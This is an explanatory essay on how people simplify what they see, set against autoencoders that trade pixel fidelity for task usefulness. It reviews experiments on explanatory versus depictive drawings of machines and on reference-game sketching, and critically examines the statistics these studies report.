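# Usefulness over likeness: how people simplify what they see, and what that means for machine representations people can inspect

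## What "useful" and "faithful" mean for a picture or a code

A photograph of a bicycle and a diagram from its repair manual show the same machine but keep different information. The photograph keeps the colour of the frame, the scuffs on the saddle and the wall behind. The diagram drops nearly all of that. It may leave out the saddle, draw the chain thicker than it is, spread the rear gears apart so that each is visible, and add an arrow to show which way the pedals turn. The photograph is more useful for finding the bicycle in a crowded rack, and the diagram is more useful for putting the chain back on.

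The diagram is a visual abstraction, which is a simplified representation of something seen, on paper or in the mind, that keeps some information and drops the rest. Visual fidelity is how well a representation preserves the appearance of the thing, such as the look, size and position of its parts. The photograph has much higher visual fidelity than the diagram. Functional information is information that helps with a task. For the rider with the loose chain, that includes how the chain runs and which part to push to slacken it.

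A list of parts alone isn't functional information of this kind. Huey, Lu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a bicycle in *Visual explanations prioritize functional properties at the expense of visual fidelity*. "A bicycle has two wheels, pedals, and a chain" is a description, while "A bicycle is for riding somewhere" gives the purpose without mentioning any parts. Only a mechanistic explanation, which traces how the pedals turn the drive wheel through the chain, would help with the repair.

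People who design scientific images have tried to define "abstraction" more precisely. Viola, Chen and Isenberg (2019), in *Visual Abstraction*, define it as a process that turns a source into a less concrete sign of it, under a "point of view" that is set by the task and determines which aspects stay. A road map, for instance, can draw streets much wider than scale and smooth out their small bends, which suits a driver but would mislead a surveyor. They call an abstraction "meaningful" if it preserves the key aspects for a given purpose and spares the viewer effort. A meaningful abstraction therefore keeps what matters by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. The plainer definition above leaves open whether the part that stays is the useful part, so experiments can test that.

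Fidelity also takes more than one form. Saharan, Oliver and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Fidelity in Didactic Visualization*, object to the habit of ranking teaching images on one line from abstract to realistic. They split fidelity into five dimensions, with subdivisions that include "functional fidelity", meaning how well an image represents causes and effects within a system. In this sense the repair diagram is highly faithful to the mechanism, though not to the surface. (Visual fidelity, as defined above, covers appearance only.) In their hand-picked collection of 175 images, animations and interactive graphics, 139 showed causal relationships and 110 reproduced something of how the subject looks, so at least 74 did both. The coding recorded only presence or absence, so it can't show how much of one a designer gave up for the other. It does show that an image can have both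 usefulness and likeness. They compete when strokes, drawing time, the viewer's attention or bits in a file are limited.

For some tasks, a picture has to be a close likeness to be useful. In *Drawing as a versatile cognitive tool*, a review of the psychology of drawing, Fan, Bainbridge and colleagues give botanical illustrations and anatomical drawings as cases where high visual fidelity is paramount. A botanist comparing two orchids, for example, wants the exact outline of the petal. Any test of whether people put usefulness before likeness therefore needs a task where the most useful picture is not the closest likeness.

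### How strong is the claim?

"People keep what is useful and drop what is merely faithful" can mean at least three things, each stronger than the one before:

- (a) People can favour function when someone asks them to explain how a thing works.
- (b) People favour function by default, whenever they simplify, whether or not anyone has asked for an explanation.
- (c) The mind builds its own visual representations that way, so that what a person perceives and remembers has already lost much of the useless detail before any drawing starts.

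Testing (a) is fairly simple. Huey and colleagues asked people for two kinds of drawing of the same sort of object, explanations that show how it works and depictions that show what it looks like, and compared what went into each.

The default claim, (b), is harder, partly because of the word "function". A quick line drawing made to show what a machine looks like is also a simplification, so if (b) holds, that drawing should lean towards the working parts too. A defender could reply that the drawing was meant to help a friend recognise the machine, so its appearance was the functional information. But if "function" covers whatever the drawer wanted to convey, the claim can't fail. To keep (b) testable, the experimenter has to name the task and the information it needs before looking at what people keep.

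There are hints of (b) in children's drawings. Fan and colleagues report that five- and six-year-olds who draw a mug with its handle out of sight often include the handle anyway, though nobody asked them to explain mugs. The handle marks the object as a mug, but it is debatable whether that counts as function or as likeness to mugs in general.

Claim (c) concerns something nobody can observe directly, so the arguments for it rely on theory and models. One starting point is that vision has limited capacity. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026) treats both human and machine vision as lossy compression, in which a system must give up some fidelity to stay within its capacity. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish (c), because information can be lost for no useful purpose, as in a blurred photograph. Claim (c) also requires that the demands of use determine which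 information is lost.

*Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (2026) supports that step. Meta-learning means training a network across many tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. This pressure towards flexible reuse made the network's internal representations match human similarity judgements and activity in high-level visual cortex more closely, with no training on human data. A comparison model trained on the same tasks without meta-learning did not show this change. The match with early visual areas did not improve. The result shows that such a pressure is enough to produce human-like representations in a network, but it does not show that the pressure produced them in people.

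### Encoders, codes and decoders

Machine learning has its own versions of "faithful" and "useful", and both are measured numerically. The standard set-up is the autoencoder, a pair of neural networks (mathematical functions with many adjustable values, which training tunes step by step). The first network, the encoder, takes in an image as a list of pixel brightnesses, which for a small greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is 784 numbers. It turns this list into a much shorter one, perhaps 32 numbers, called the code. The second network, the decoder, receives only the code and has to reconstruct all 784 pixels from it.

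The gap between the original and the rebuilt picture is the reconstruction error. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025), which sets out this architecture in textbook form, gives mean squared error (MSE) as one of its two common measures. For an image with *d* pixels, where *x* stands for the original values and *x̂* for the rebuilt ones:

MSE = (1/*d*) × Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̂ᵢ*)²

Suppose a picture has four pixels with brightnesses 10, 10, 200 and 200, and the decoder rebuilds them as 12, 8, 200 and 190. The errors are 2, 2, 0 and 10 in size. Their squares add up to 108, and dividing by four gives an MSE of 27. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to lower the average MSE over a large set of images.

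Low MSE is the machine counterpart of visual fidelity because MSE measures only how closely the decoder reproduces each pixel of the original. The formula has no term for what a pixel depicts. An error of 10 on a pixel of the bicycle's chain raises the MSE as much as an error of 10 on a pixel of the wall behind it, and the wall usually has more pixels.

A short code cannot keep everything in an image, and the formula determines what is lost first. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) presents the autoencoder as a generalisation of principal component analysis, an older method that allows only linear maps for encoding and decoding. In that simpler case, the best code keeps exactly the directions along which the images vary most and discards the rest. But variation in pixels is a poor guide to importance. A change of lighting alters nearly every pixel in a photograph of a bicycle,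 while a missing chain alters very few.

The counterpart of usefulness is task accuracy. Another network, the predictor, receives the code and answers a question about the image, such as whether it shows a shirt or a shoe. This use of the code is called the downstream task, and accuracy is the share of answers that are right. High accuracy means that the code contains the information the question requires in a form the predictor can use. The form matters. In the experiments of *SEMASIA* (2026), an encoder trained on classification sorted its codes into well-defined clusters by class. An encoder of the same design trained only on reconstruction did not, because that objective doesn't reward grouping similar things together.

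The distinction between useful and faithful matters because low reconstruction error does not guarantee high accuracy. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) compared networks with the same reconstruction error on a ten-class image recognition task and found accuracies from 50% to almost 90%, so nobody could have chosen the best network from the error alone.

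*You've Seen Enough* (Pham-Dinh, Nami and colleagues, 2026) describes a codec, a program that compresses images and rebuilds them, for street scenes that another program must segment, or divide into regions such as road, car and pole. Training stopped rewarding pixel quality beyond a set level and left the remaining bits to the segmentation task. In one low-bitrate scene, which the researchers chose as representative, pixel quality fell from 36.5 to 31.1 decibels at nearly the same file size, or about three and a half times the squared error. The segmentation score, which measures overlap between the predicted and true regions, rose from 33.2% to 42.4%. Over the full validation set, their best version needed about 30% fewer bits for equal segmentation performance than a codec trained only for pixel fidelity and small files.

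Astronomy offers a counterexample. In *JAISP*, Hemmati, Helou and colleagues (2026) wanted one representation of images from two telescopes that was good enough to detect faint sources and locate them very precisely. They first tried to make the codes from the two instruments agree without rebuilding any pixels, but several designs of this type were not spatially precise enough. Rebuilding pixels worked. When a task depends on exact positions, a code has to preserve them to be useful. But most of any such image is empty sky, so a network could score well on plain pixel error while reproducing the stars badly. The researchers therefore had to choose which pixels mattered, and gave extra weight to those that carry signal from a source.

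The two vocabularies don't fully match, because a drawing can be faithful and still have a high reconstruction error. In a careful line drawing of a bicycle, every part can be the right size and in the right place. But if the drawing is laid over a colour photograph of the bicycle, the pixel error is very large, because most of the drawing is white paper. Huey and colleagues judged fidelity by the size and position of the drawn parts and by whether strangers could match a drawing to its machine, not by reconstruction error.

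### From drawings to codes

The claim entered machine learning through a citation. In a study published in *Cognition* in March 2023, Huey and colleagues reported that explanatory drawings made it easier for strangers to infer how to operate a machine but harder to tell which machine it was. They described such drawings as "not necessarily superior" to depictions, but as a tool for conveying knowledge at a particular level of abstraction. Fan and colleagues, whose review shares an author with the study, limited the finding to visual explanations when they summarised it. They also inferred from it, more broadly, that people can represent the same object internally at different levels of abstraction.

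Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023) cited the study the same year in *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, in a paragraph on human cognition as the compression of relevant information. Their motivating example is a birdwatcher who talks about sparrows and goldfinches with experts, and about red and yellow birds with a six-year-old at home. They wanted neural networks with a similar range, so they trained encoders whose codes run from fine to coarse and let a person choose the level that suits a new task. In arguing for this approach, they write that visual abstractions "prioritize functional properties, i.e. downstream task use", at the expense of visual fidelity, by which they mean image reconstruction.

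That sentence differs from the title of the study it cites in three ways. "Visual explanations" has become "visual abstractions", which covers every simplified picture and possibly every simplified mental image. Functional properties, which for Huey and colleagues meant how the parts of a machine move and interact, now include whatever a later task may need, such as sorting clothes into tops and shoes. Visual fidelity, which meant what parts look like and where they are, now means rebuilding an image from a code. On the scale above, the wording moves from (a) to (b), and the surrounding discussion of perception and cognition as compression brings it close to (c). Peng, Tucker and colleagues then say the idea inspired them to train networks to produce abstractions that people will find useful across many tasks.

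## Drawing how a machine works versus how it looks

The study that Peng, Tucker and colleagues cite used 300 drawings of six machines and built on earlier research on arrows in diagrams. Heiser and Tversky (2006), in *Arrows in Comprehending and Producing Mechanical Diagrams*, gave 240 psychology students a short written description of a car brake, a bicycle pump or a pulley system, and asked them to draw what it was meant to convey. Some students read a structural description, which listed the parts and their positions. Others read a functional one, which described how the parts work, for example that brake fluid runs down a tube and presses on small pistons, which push outwards. Arrows showing movement appeared in 62 of the 93 usable diagrams from functional descriptions (66.7%), but in only 16 of the 103 from structural descriptions (15.5%).

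People evidently add arrows when they need to convey movement. But Heiser and Tversky counted only what students added to a picture, mainly arrows and labelling lines, and did not record which parts of the brake or pump each student drew. A student given the functional text might have drawn every part and added arrows, or might have left out half of the brake.

Huey and colleagues turned these possibilities into rival hypotheses:

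- **Cumulative:** a person who wants to explain a machine first draws it in full, as in a depiction, and then adds symbols that show how the parts interact.
- **Dissociable:** the person picks out the parts that matter to the mechanism, shows how they interact, and leaves other parts out.

The phrase "at the expense of visual fidelity" in the study's title is accurate only if the dissociable hypothesis is right. If the cumulative hypothesis were right, an explanation would look as much like the machine as a depiction does, with a few arrows added. Drawing it would take some extra time and ink but wouldn't reduce the likeness.

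### Six machines and a light bulb

The researchers built six new machines, two with gears, two with levers and two with pulleys. Half of each machine's moving parts were causal, meaning they could switch on a light bulb, and the other half were non-causal. Within a machine, the two sets were of the same type and about the same size, so a person who drew whatever stood out would have no reason to favour the causal parts. Each machine also had structural parts, which stayed still.

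Fifty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace, watched a 30-second video of each machine. In it, a hand operated the causal and non-causal parts twice each, and only the causal part lit the bulb. After the video disappeared, an instruction asked for one of two kinds of drawing. An explanation had to help someone who didn't know the machine learn how to operate it and light the bulb, while a depiction had to help such a person identify the machine by its appearance. Each participant made three explanations and three depictions, with no time limit, using a cursor that drew in black and could not erase.

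People learned which kind of drawing to make only after watching the video, so the difference between the two sets probably arose when they chose what to draw, not while they watched. The study is therefore poor evidence for claim (c), that the mind has already discarded useless detail before drawing starts. People asked for a likeness still remembered enough of the machine's appearance to draw one that strangers could usually recognise.

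### What went into the drawings

People used about as many strokes in explanations as in depictions (averaging 20.3 and 18.9) and spent about as long on them (59.3 and 57.7 seconds). Neither difference was statistically reliable. Under the cumulative hypothesis, explanations should take more work, because they contain everything in a depiction and more. The results are only weak evidence against the hypothesis, as Huey and colleagues recognise, because two drawings can have the same number of strokes and show quite different things.

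To find out what the strokes showed, the researchers had 252 other people label them, with a colour-coded photograph of the machine for reference. At least three people labelled each stroke. All three agreed on 75.0% of strokes in depictions but only 55.5% in explanations, so explanations were harder to read even with the machine in view. Huey (2024), in *Adaptive Visualization Strategies across Drawings, Diagrams, and Data Visualizations*, a doctoral dissertation, reprints the study along with its chart of the results:

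| What the strokes showed | Explanations | Depictions |
|---|---|---|
| Causal parts | 29.4% | 26–27% |
| Non-causal parts | 20.9% | 26–27% |
| Structural parts | 25.0% | 45.8% |
| Symbols, such as arrows and motion lines | 24.8% | 1.0% |

Multiplying these shares by the average number of strokes gives a rough estimate of what a typical drawing contained. A depiction had about nine strokes for structural parts and almost none for symbols, while an explanation had about five of each. If the cumulative hypothesis were right, explanations would keep the nine structural strokes and add arrows. Instead, nearly half of the structural strokes are missing, which is the best evidence in the study for the dissociable hypothesis.

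Explanations used about six strokes for the causal parts, only slightly more than the five in depictions. They emphasised these parts mostly by leaving other things out.

The journal article overstates this gain. It reports that causal parts received 58.0% of the strokes on moving parts in explanations and 42.0% in depictions. The first figure matches the chart (29.4 out of 50.3), but the second should be about 50%, because depictions split those strokes almost equally between causal and non-causal parts. The 42% is probably a slip, since it is the share for *non-causal* parts in explanations. *How do the semantic properties of visual explanations guide causal inference?* (Huey, Walker and Fan, 2021), an earlier conference paper on the same drawings, reported 59% and 50%. The shift towards causal parts still looks real (p = 0.0006), but it is about 8 percentage points, not 16.

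(A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the instruction had made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.)

The symbols have the opposite problem, because the difference is very large but the test behind it is weak. Their share of strokes went from 1.0% to 24.8%, but the article reports p = 0.167 and still counts the result as consistent with its prediction. In the conference version, Huey and colleagues had reported 20.7% against 1.3%, with p = 0.00001. Although the article's test doesn't establish the finding, it is probably sound, since a jump this large seems unlikely to be chance, especially given that Heiser and Tversky found the same pattern with other people and other machines.

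Huey and colleagues also found that people drew the moving parts larger in explanations (72.4 pixels against 60.8, p = 0.0496) and further from their true positions (75.1 pixels against 62.3, p = 0.002). They infer that people exaggerate what matters and care less about exact layout. The size result is only just significant at the 0.05 level. It is also unclear what the size figures measure, because the methods section defines size error as an absolute difference in area, which would treat a gear drawn too small the same as one drawn too big.

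Both measurements have another problem. Before comparing a drawing with its machine, the researchers scaled the whole drawing to fit the outline of the whole machine. If someone draws two gears at the right size and distance apart but leaves out the wide frame around them, scaling stretches the gears to fill the frame's space, so they come out too large and in the wrong place. Since explanations left out more structural parts, some of their apparent distortion could be those omissions counted a second time.

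### What strangers could do with the drawings

A drawing might look functional without being useful, so the researchers showed the drawings to new groups of people, who had not seen the videos, and gave each group a different task.

Fifty students were shown drawings, each in the middle of a ring of six photographs, one per machine, and clicked on the machine they thought it showed. They were right 81.5% of the time with depictions and 65.4% with explanations, and they were slightly slower with explanations. This is the study's strongest evidence that drawing to explain a machine reduces fidelity, and the gap was about as large in the earlier versions of the analysis. The loss was only partial, since students still did better with explanations than the 17% expected from guessing. They also beat the stricter baseline of 50% that Huey and colleagues used, which assumed that viewers would mostly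 confuse the two machines of the same type.

Another 297 people had to identify the part that controls the light. They saw a photograph of the machine, then a drawing of it, then the photograph again with one causal and one non-causal part highlighted, and chose between the two. Viewers were right 70.2% of the time with explanations and 72.1% with depictions, which is no reliable difference (p = 0.4), even though explanations gave a larger share of strokes to the causal part and so should have helped. Viewers did answer about a third of a second faster with explanations.

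The drawings may hardly have mattered in this test, as Huey and colleagues themselves note. The viewers had the photograph in front of them, and no comparison group did the task without a drawing, so some or most of the 70% may have come from looking at the machine in the photograph.

Earlier analyses of this test found that explanations did worse than depictions. In the conference version, with 633 viewers, Huey and colleagues reported a reliable difference, 68% against 72%. *Visual explanations prioritize functional properties* (2021), a preprint of the journal article, reported nearly the same gap. Both analyses adjusted for how many strokes of each type a drawing contained. That adjustment is questionable, because the choice of strokes is much of what makes a drawing an explanation. The journal article dropped it, which suits the question better, but a result that changes from "worse"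 to "no different" depending on the model is weak evidence either way.

Huey and colleagues suspect that the extra emphasis didn't help because their drawers, who probably had no training in making diagrams, cut too much of the machine's structure. The conference paper had predicted that a good explanation would highlight the causal parts while keeping enough structure for a viewer to map the drawing back onto the machine. When a lever is drawn on its own, viewers can see it easily, but it is hard to tell where it belongs on the machine. A professional illustrator might keep the frame as a faint outline, which could change the result of the test.

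The conference version had only these two tests, and explanations did worse than depictions on both. The evidence that explanations are more useful comes from a third test, which the researchers added later. They showed 267 people a drawing without a photograph and asked how to operate the machine, with the options "Pull", "Push", "Rotate" and "I don't know". People clicked the right action 42.5% of the time with explanations and 26.1% with depictions (p = 0.00001).

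The article sets chance at 33% because there were three possible actions, so the depictions, at about 26%, look worse than blind guessing. The "I don't know" button probably explains this. If viewers learned nothing from a drawing, and about one in five clicked "I don't know" while the rest guessed, about 26% would be right. So part of the 16-point gap between explanations and depictions may come from viewers of depictions declining to guess. Their declining to guess can't explain the whole gap, because guessing alone would not produce the explanations' 42.5%.

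(The preprint stated that neither kind of drawing beat chance on this test. Its coefficients, however, imply a comparison with 50%, which is the wrong mark for three options. The journal article's 95% confidence interval for explanations runs from 37% to 48%, entirely above a third.)

People do seem to have learned something about how to work the machine from the explanatory drawings, but it is unclear which parts of the drawings helped. A curved arrow next to a gear practically means "Rotate", whether or not the drawer left out the frame. Nobody tested the obvious comparison, a full depiction with arrows added.

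An experiment by Heiser and Tversky suggests that a drawing can convey how a machine works without leaving out any of its structure. They gave 67 students a printed diagram of a brake, pump or pulley system, with or without arrows, and asked for a written description. Adding arrows raised the average number of statements about function from 1.26 to 2.24 and cut the number about structure from 1.65 to 0.52, even though the diagrams with arrows still showed the complete structure.

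Saharan and colleagues complain that, across research on teaching images, several features of a picture change together, so nobody can tell which one caused the effect on the viewer. The machine study has the same problem, because the choice of parts, the arrows and the layout all changed at once. It shows that people leave out structure when they explain, but not that doing so improves the explanation. The results on finding the right part hint that it may make the explanation worse.

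### Function when someone asks for it

The same 50 people made both kinds of drawing. When asked to show what a machine looks like, they included the frame and used almost no arrows, and strangers recognised the drawings four times out of five. So they were willing and able to draw a faithful likeness when asked for one. The study therefore supports claim (a), that people can favour function when asked to explain, but not claim (b), that they do so whenever they simplify.

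Everyone who made a depiction had just watched a hand light the bulb with one part and fail to light it with another. If people favour function by default, they should have put at least somewhat more strokes on the causal part, but in the corrected figure, causal and non-causal parts got almost identical shares. The 42% given in the article would imply that people who draw for appearance actively neglect the working parts, which would be strange and seems not to be true.

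A defender of (b) can fairly reply that the instruction to make a likeness overrode the default. The study can't rule (b) out, because both instructions named a purpose and a viewer, and nobody got the neutral instruction to "draw this machine". Huey and colleagues write that people "spontaneously prioritize functional information when producing visual explanations". Participants did choose what to draw spontaneously, since nobody told them to use arrows or skip the frame, but the experimenters gave them the aim of explaining.

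The students who drew from structural descriptions in Heiser and Tversky's experiment came closer to a neutral condition, because nobody asked them to explain anything. Sixteen of the 103 still added arrows, and all 16 had high mechanical ability by their own rating. Perhaps mechanically minded people think of function unprompted. But the structural text for the brake also mentioned that the pistons "can move outward", so these students may just have been drawing what they read.

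The instructions were also ambiguous about what "how it works" meant. Huey and colleagues point out that some people may have tried to explain how these particular gears turn on the light, and others how gears work in general. Someone explaining gears in general would have had no reason to preserve the look of this machine, so their drawing would be harder to match to its photograph. In that case, some of the lost fidelity came from drawing a different subject, not from explaining the machine in front of them.

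The machines were also unusual in that half of their moving parts did nothing. The experiment required this, but it is rare in real equipment. Nearly every moving part on a bicycle contributes to the ride, so an explanation of one would have fewer idle parts to leave out and might lose less likeness than the explanations did here.

### Other goals, other pictures

There seems to be no direct replication of the machine study, with new drawers and new machines. The closest extensions are in Huey's dissertation, which applies the same two hypotheses to ordinary objects and to graphs. (Its chapter on machines is a reprint of the journal article, so it doesn't count as separate evidence.)

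Huey and co-workers collected more than 12,000 drawings of objects from 32 categories. Some people drew a category in general, such as a cat, and others drew a specific example of it. Some worked from a photograph and others from a written label. Drawings of a specific example had more detail and more parts, but strangers found them harder to categorize. Among the drawings made from photographs, strangers found those of a specific example easier to match to the right photograph.

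Drawings made from a photograph were harder to categorise than drawings made from a label. If people drew a particular cat by drawing a general cat and then adding its markings, both kinds of drawing should be equally easy to recognise as a cat, so Huey concludes that this evidence also favours the dissociable hypothesis. Part of the difference may arise because a faithful drawing of an odd-looking cat also looks odd. The difference was smaller when the photograph showed a more typical example.

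Drawing one specific cat so that others can identify it takes visual detail, as botanical illustration does, and people included that detail. This fits the broad claim that people adapt drawings to their purpose, but it isn't evidence that they prefer functional properties in the mechanical sense.

With graphs, people chose among ready-made designs to help someone else answer a question about the data. They reliably picked graphs that contained the answer over graphs that didn't. In one experiment, they showed no clear preference for the informative bar graphs that viewers would read faster and more accurately, but in a second experiment with a wider range of graphs, they did prefer the ones that were easier to read in this way. People in the second experiment also generally preferred simpler graphs that plotted fewer variables. This preference looks more like a default than anything in the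 machine study does, but it favors simplicity, and a simple graph can leave out what the viewer needs.

A simplified drawing can still be faithful to some features of its subject. *Visual Stenography* (2025) describes how people sketched noisy line charts. They drew the trends and the most prominent peaks and valleys fairly accurately, but mostly just suggested the noise and repeating patterns with marks that did not match the data. The researchers acknowledge that the distinction between accurate and suggested features is partly subjective.

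## Drawing games: what people keep when a partner must guess

The machine study varied the instruction while keeping the machines the same. In drawing games, the instruction is always to help a partner pick out one object, and researchers vary the other objects the partner might confuse it with. This determines what counts as useful before anyone draws, because the drawing has to rule out those other objects.

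In what psychologists call a reference game, one player, the sketcher, sees four pictures and draws the one marked as the target. The other player, the viewer, sees the same four pictures in a different arrangement and clicks on the one the drawing seems to show. If the target is a basset hound and the other pictures show a car, a chair and a bird, a snout and a tail will probably be enough, but if they show three other dogs, the viewer needs to see the long ears and short legs.

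In *Pragmatic Inference and Visual Abstraction Enable Contextual Flexibility During Visual Communication*, Fan, Hawkins and colleagues (2019) ran this game online with 192 people in pairs. They used 32 objects, eight each of birds, cars, chairs and dogs, all shown from the same angle and in the same light. The four objects came from one category on "close" trials and from different categories on "far" trials. Sketchers drew with a mouse, could not erase, and had no time limit. Both players earned a small bonus for each correct answer. They got nothing extra for speed, although online workers have their own reasons to finish quickly.

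Afterwards, 112 new people saw the drawings outside the game and tried to match each one to the right object out of all 32.

| | Close trials | Far trials |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing time | 30.3 s | 13.7 s |
| Strokes | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| Share of canvas covered | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Partner chose the target (of 4) | 87.9% | 99.7% |
| Stranger chose the target (of 32) | 54.2% | 37.5% |

The stroke counts here reverse the ones in the article, which almost certainly swaps the labels for far and close trials. It gives 13.5 strokes for far trials and 8.03 for close trials, but the same sentence describes fewer strokes on far trials. Fan and colleagues' preprint has the same error. The abstract and *Communicating semantic part information in drawings* (Mukherjee, Hawkins and Fan, 2019), which uses the same drawings, also report fewer strokes on far trials.

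On far trials, people spent less than half as long on a drawing as on close trials, and their partners almost never guessed wrong. The extra work on close trials made each drawing more like the particular object, since strangers matched those drawings to the right objects more often.

The 37.5% for far drawings is higher than the task required. A partner on a far trial only had to know that the object was a dog. If the drawings had conveyed nothing more, strangers would have had to guess among eight dogs, and been right about 12.5% of the time. So people dropped a good deal of the unneeded likeness but kept some of it. Perhaps it is easier to copy the dog on the screen than to invent a generic one, though we can't tell from this experiment.

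To see where the strokes went, Mukherjee and colleagues had people label the parts in the drawings, then analysed 864 drawings that three people had labelled completely. Sparse and detailed drawings of the same object emphasised similar parts, but the detailed drawings differed more from one object to another. In close drawings, slightly more of the parts took two or more strokes (55.8% against 52.0%). Sketchers who needed to convey more seem mostly to have worked harder on the same parts. In the explanatory drawings of machines, by contrast, people left out much of the frame.

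### A model of the sketcher

Fan and colleagues also built a mathematical model of the sketcher's choice. The model scores each available drawing by how much the viewer would learn from it, subtracts the effort of making it, and turns the scores into probabilities. The available drawings were 64 averages of people's drawings, one for each object in each type of trial.

The first ingredient is resemblance, sim(*s*, *t*), which measures how strongly drawing *s* corresponds to target *t* on a scale from 0 to 1. Fan and colleagues estimated it from the strangers' answers. If 60% of them matched a type of drawing to the basset, its resemblance to the basset was 0.6.

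The second is diagnosticity, which is how well the drawing tells the target apart from the alternatives present. To calculate it, the model imagines a viewer who is more likely to pick an object the more the drawing resembles it. The probability that this viewer picks the target is:

V(*t* | *s*, O) = exp(α · sim(*s*, *t*)) / Σᵢ exp(α · sim(*s*, *oᵢ*))

Here O is the set of four objects, and the sum runs over all of them, including the target. The number α sets how reliably the viewer picks the best match. Diagnosticity is the natural logarithm of this probability, so it is zero if the viewer is certain to choose correctly and falls further below zero as mistakes become more likely.

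A weight *w* between 0 and 1 mixes the two ingredients into a single measure of informativity:

I = *w* · ln V(*t* | *s*, O) + (1 − *w*) · sim(*s*, *t*)

The overall score, or utility, subtracts the cost C, which is drawing time rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

U = β · I − γ · C

β and γ set how much informativity and cost matter. Finally, the softmax function converts utilities into probabilities by dividing exp(U) for each drawing by the sum of exp(U) over all the available drawings. Drawings with higher utility are more likely to be chosen, but every drawing has some chance.

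An invented example shows how the parts interact. Say the sketcher can make a detailed drawing of the basset (resemblance 0.6, cost 0.5) or a quick one (resemblance 0.3, cost 0.1). On a close trial, the detailed drawing has a resemblance of 0.1 to each of the other dogs and the quick one 0.2. On a far trial, neither looks at all like the other objects. With α, β and γ all set to 10 and *w* to 0.5, the model gives:

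| | Viewer is right | Informativity | Utility | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close trial, detailed | 98% | 0.29 | −2.1 | 75% |
| Close trial, quick | 48% | −0.22 | −3.2 | 25% |
| Far trial, detailed | 99% | 0.30 | −2.0 | 14% |
| Far trial, quick | 87% | 0.08 | −0.2 | 86% |

On the close trial, a viewer who sees the quick drawing guesses correctly only about half the time, so the detailed drawing is worth the extra effort. On the far trial, the added detail helps little, so the quick drawing is the better choice.

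Setting *w* to 0 removes diagnosticity, the only term that depends on the other three objects. In the example, the quick drawing then scores higher on both kinds of trial. Setting γ to 0 removes cost, and the detailed drawing scores higher on both.

Fan and colleagues compared the full model with these two reduced versions using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another and penalise needless flexibility. Across five ways of splitting the data, the median log Bayes factor in favour of the full model was 16.1 against the version without context and 9.54 against the version without cost. If these are natural logarithms, the second figure means that the data are about 14,000 times more probable under the full model than under the version without cost.

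That is strong evidence that the full model is better than the reduced ones, but its predictions are still rough. When ranking the close and far versions of the same object's drawing, it put the right one first only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reduced versions did no better than guessing. The version without context predicted drawings that took the same effort on both kinds of trial. The version that ignored effort did predict more effortful drawings on close trials, but its drawings took too much effort on both.

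The evidence for cost also depends on how the model measures resemblance. In a second set of tests, Fan and colleagues replaced the strangers' judgements with the output of VGG-19, a neural network trained to recognise objects in photographs, plus a small network trained on some of the strangers' judgements. Context still mattered, with a median log Bayes factor of 28.1, but the median for cost fell to 1.98, and the version without cost did slightly better in two of the five splits.

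These tests also showed that pixel-like information wasn't enough to judge resemblance. Using features from a late layer of VGG-19, which respond to things like object identity, the model ranked the right drawing about third out of 64 on average. Using features from an early layer, which stay much closer to the raw image, it ranked the right drawing about 23rd. (Fan and colleagues use "visual abstraction" for the ability to see that a drawing corresponds to an object, rather than for the simplified drawing itself.)

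### Why resemblance stays in the model

The formula rewards resemblance even if the sketcher only wants the viewer to pick the right object, because diagnosticity depends on resemblance. The simulated viewer judges only by how much the drawing looks like each object, so a drawing can single out the target only by looking more like it than like the others.

The formula also has a separate term for resemblance, which is useful because the viewer's probabilities depend only on the *differences* between resemblance scores. A drawing that scores 0.3 for the target chair and 0.2 for each of the other three is exactly as diagnostic as one that scores 0.1 for the target and 0 for the rest, even though the second drawing hardly looks like any of the chairs. The separate term favours the first drawing because it looks more like the target.

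It is less certain that people give likeness this extra weight. Fan and colleagues tested versions without diagnosticity and without cost, but not a version with *w* set to 1, which would have removed only the separate resemblance term. The best support is indirect. The far drawings resembled the particular object more than the game required.

### Drawing a cat or drawing this cat

In the game, the aim was always to single out one object. Yang and Fan (2021) varied the aim in *Visual communication of object concepts at different levels of abstraction*. The larger of their two experiments, with 384 people, apparently produced the collection of drawings that Huey's dissertation later examined. For that collection, people saw either a photograph or a word, then drew either a specific example or the category in general.

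People averaged 13.6 strokes when drawing a specific example and 9.8 when drawing a category. They averaged 12.5 strokes after seeing a photograph and 10.9 after seeing a word. The purpose of the drawing therefore affected its level of detail more than whether the drawer had just looked at a picture.

The drawings of specific examples had more strokes but took less time, 15.3 seconds against 18.7, perhaps because people needed a while to decide what a typical cat looks like. Drawing time therefore isn't a general measure of detail, though it rose with the number of strokes in the drawing game, where the model used it as the cost.

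Yang and Fan used VGG-19 instead of strangers to measure how clearly each drawing showed its category, and again the extra detail didn't help. The log-odds for the right category averaged 2.89 for category drawings (odds of roughly 18 to 1) and 1.72 for drawings of a specific example (roughly 6 to 1).

The two experiments gave opposite results on the effect of photographs. In the first, which had 57 participants and 12 categories, drawings made from a photograph showed the category more clearly than drawings made from a word, but in the second they showed it less clearly. Yang and Fan suspect that the choice of photographs explains this. The first experiment used only very typical examples, while the second used 1,024 photographs that varied in viewpoint, lighting and clutter. Within the second experiment, more typical photographs also led to clearer drawings.

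One instruction probably exaggerated the effect of purpose. People who saw a photograph but had to draw the category were told to make a recognisable drawing, "but not one that could be matched to the image I was shown", so they had to avoid likeness. Purpose did have a larger effect on how clearly a drawing showed its category among people who saw photographs. But people who saw only a word had no photograph to avoid matching, and in the analysis of strokes the effect of purpose did not depend on which cue people had seen.

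### Eight rounds with the same partner

Partners who play repeatedly can rely on their earlier drawings. In *Visual resemblance and interaction history jointly constrain pictorial meaning*, Hawkins, Sano and colleagues (2023) had 69 pairs play a longer game in which every object was a chair. The chairs came from two groups of similar designs, roughly dining chairs and waiting-room chairs. Each sketcher drew four of the chairs eight times and four others twice, once at the start and once at the end. This time, the viewer could click before the drawing was finished, and quick correct answers earned more.

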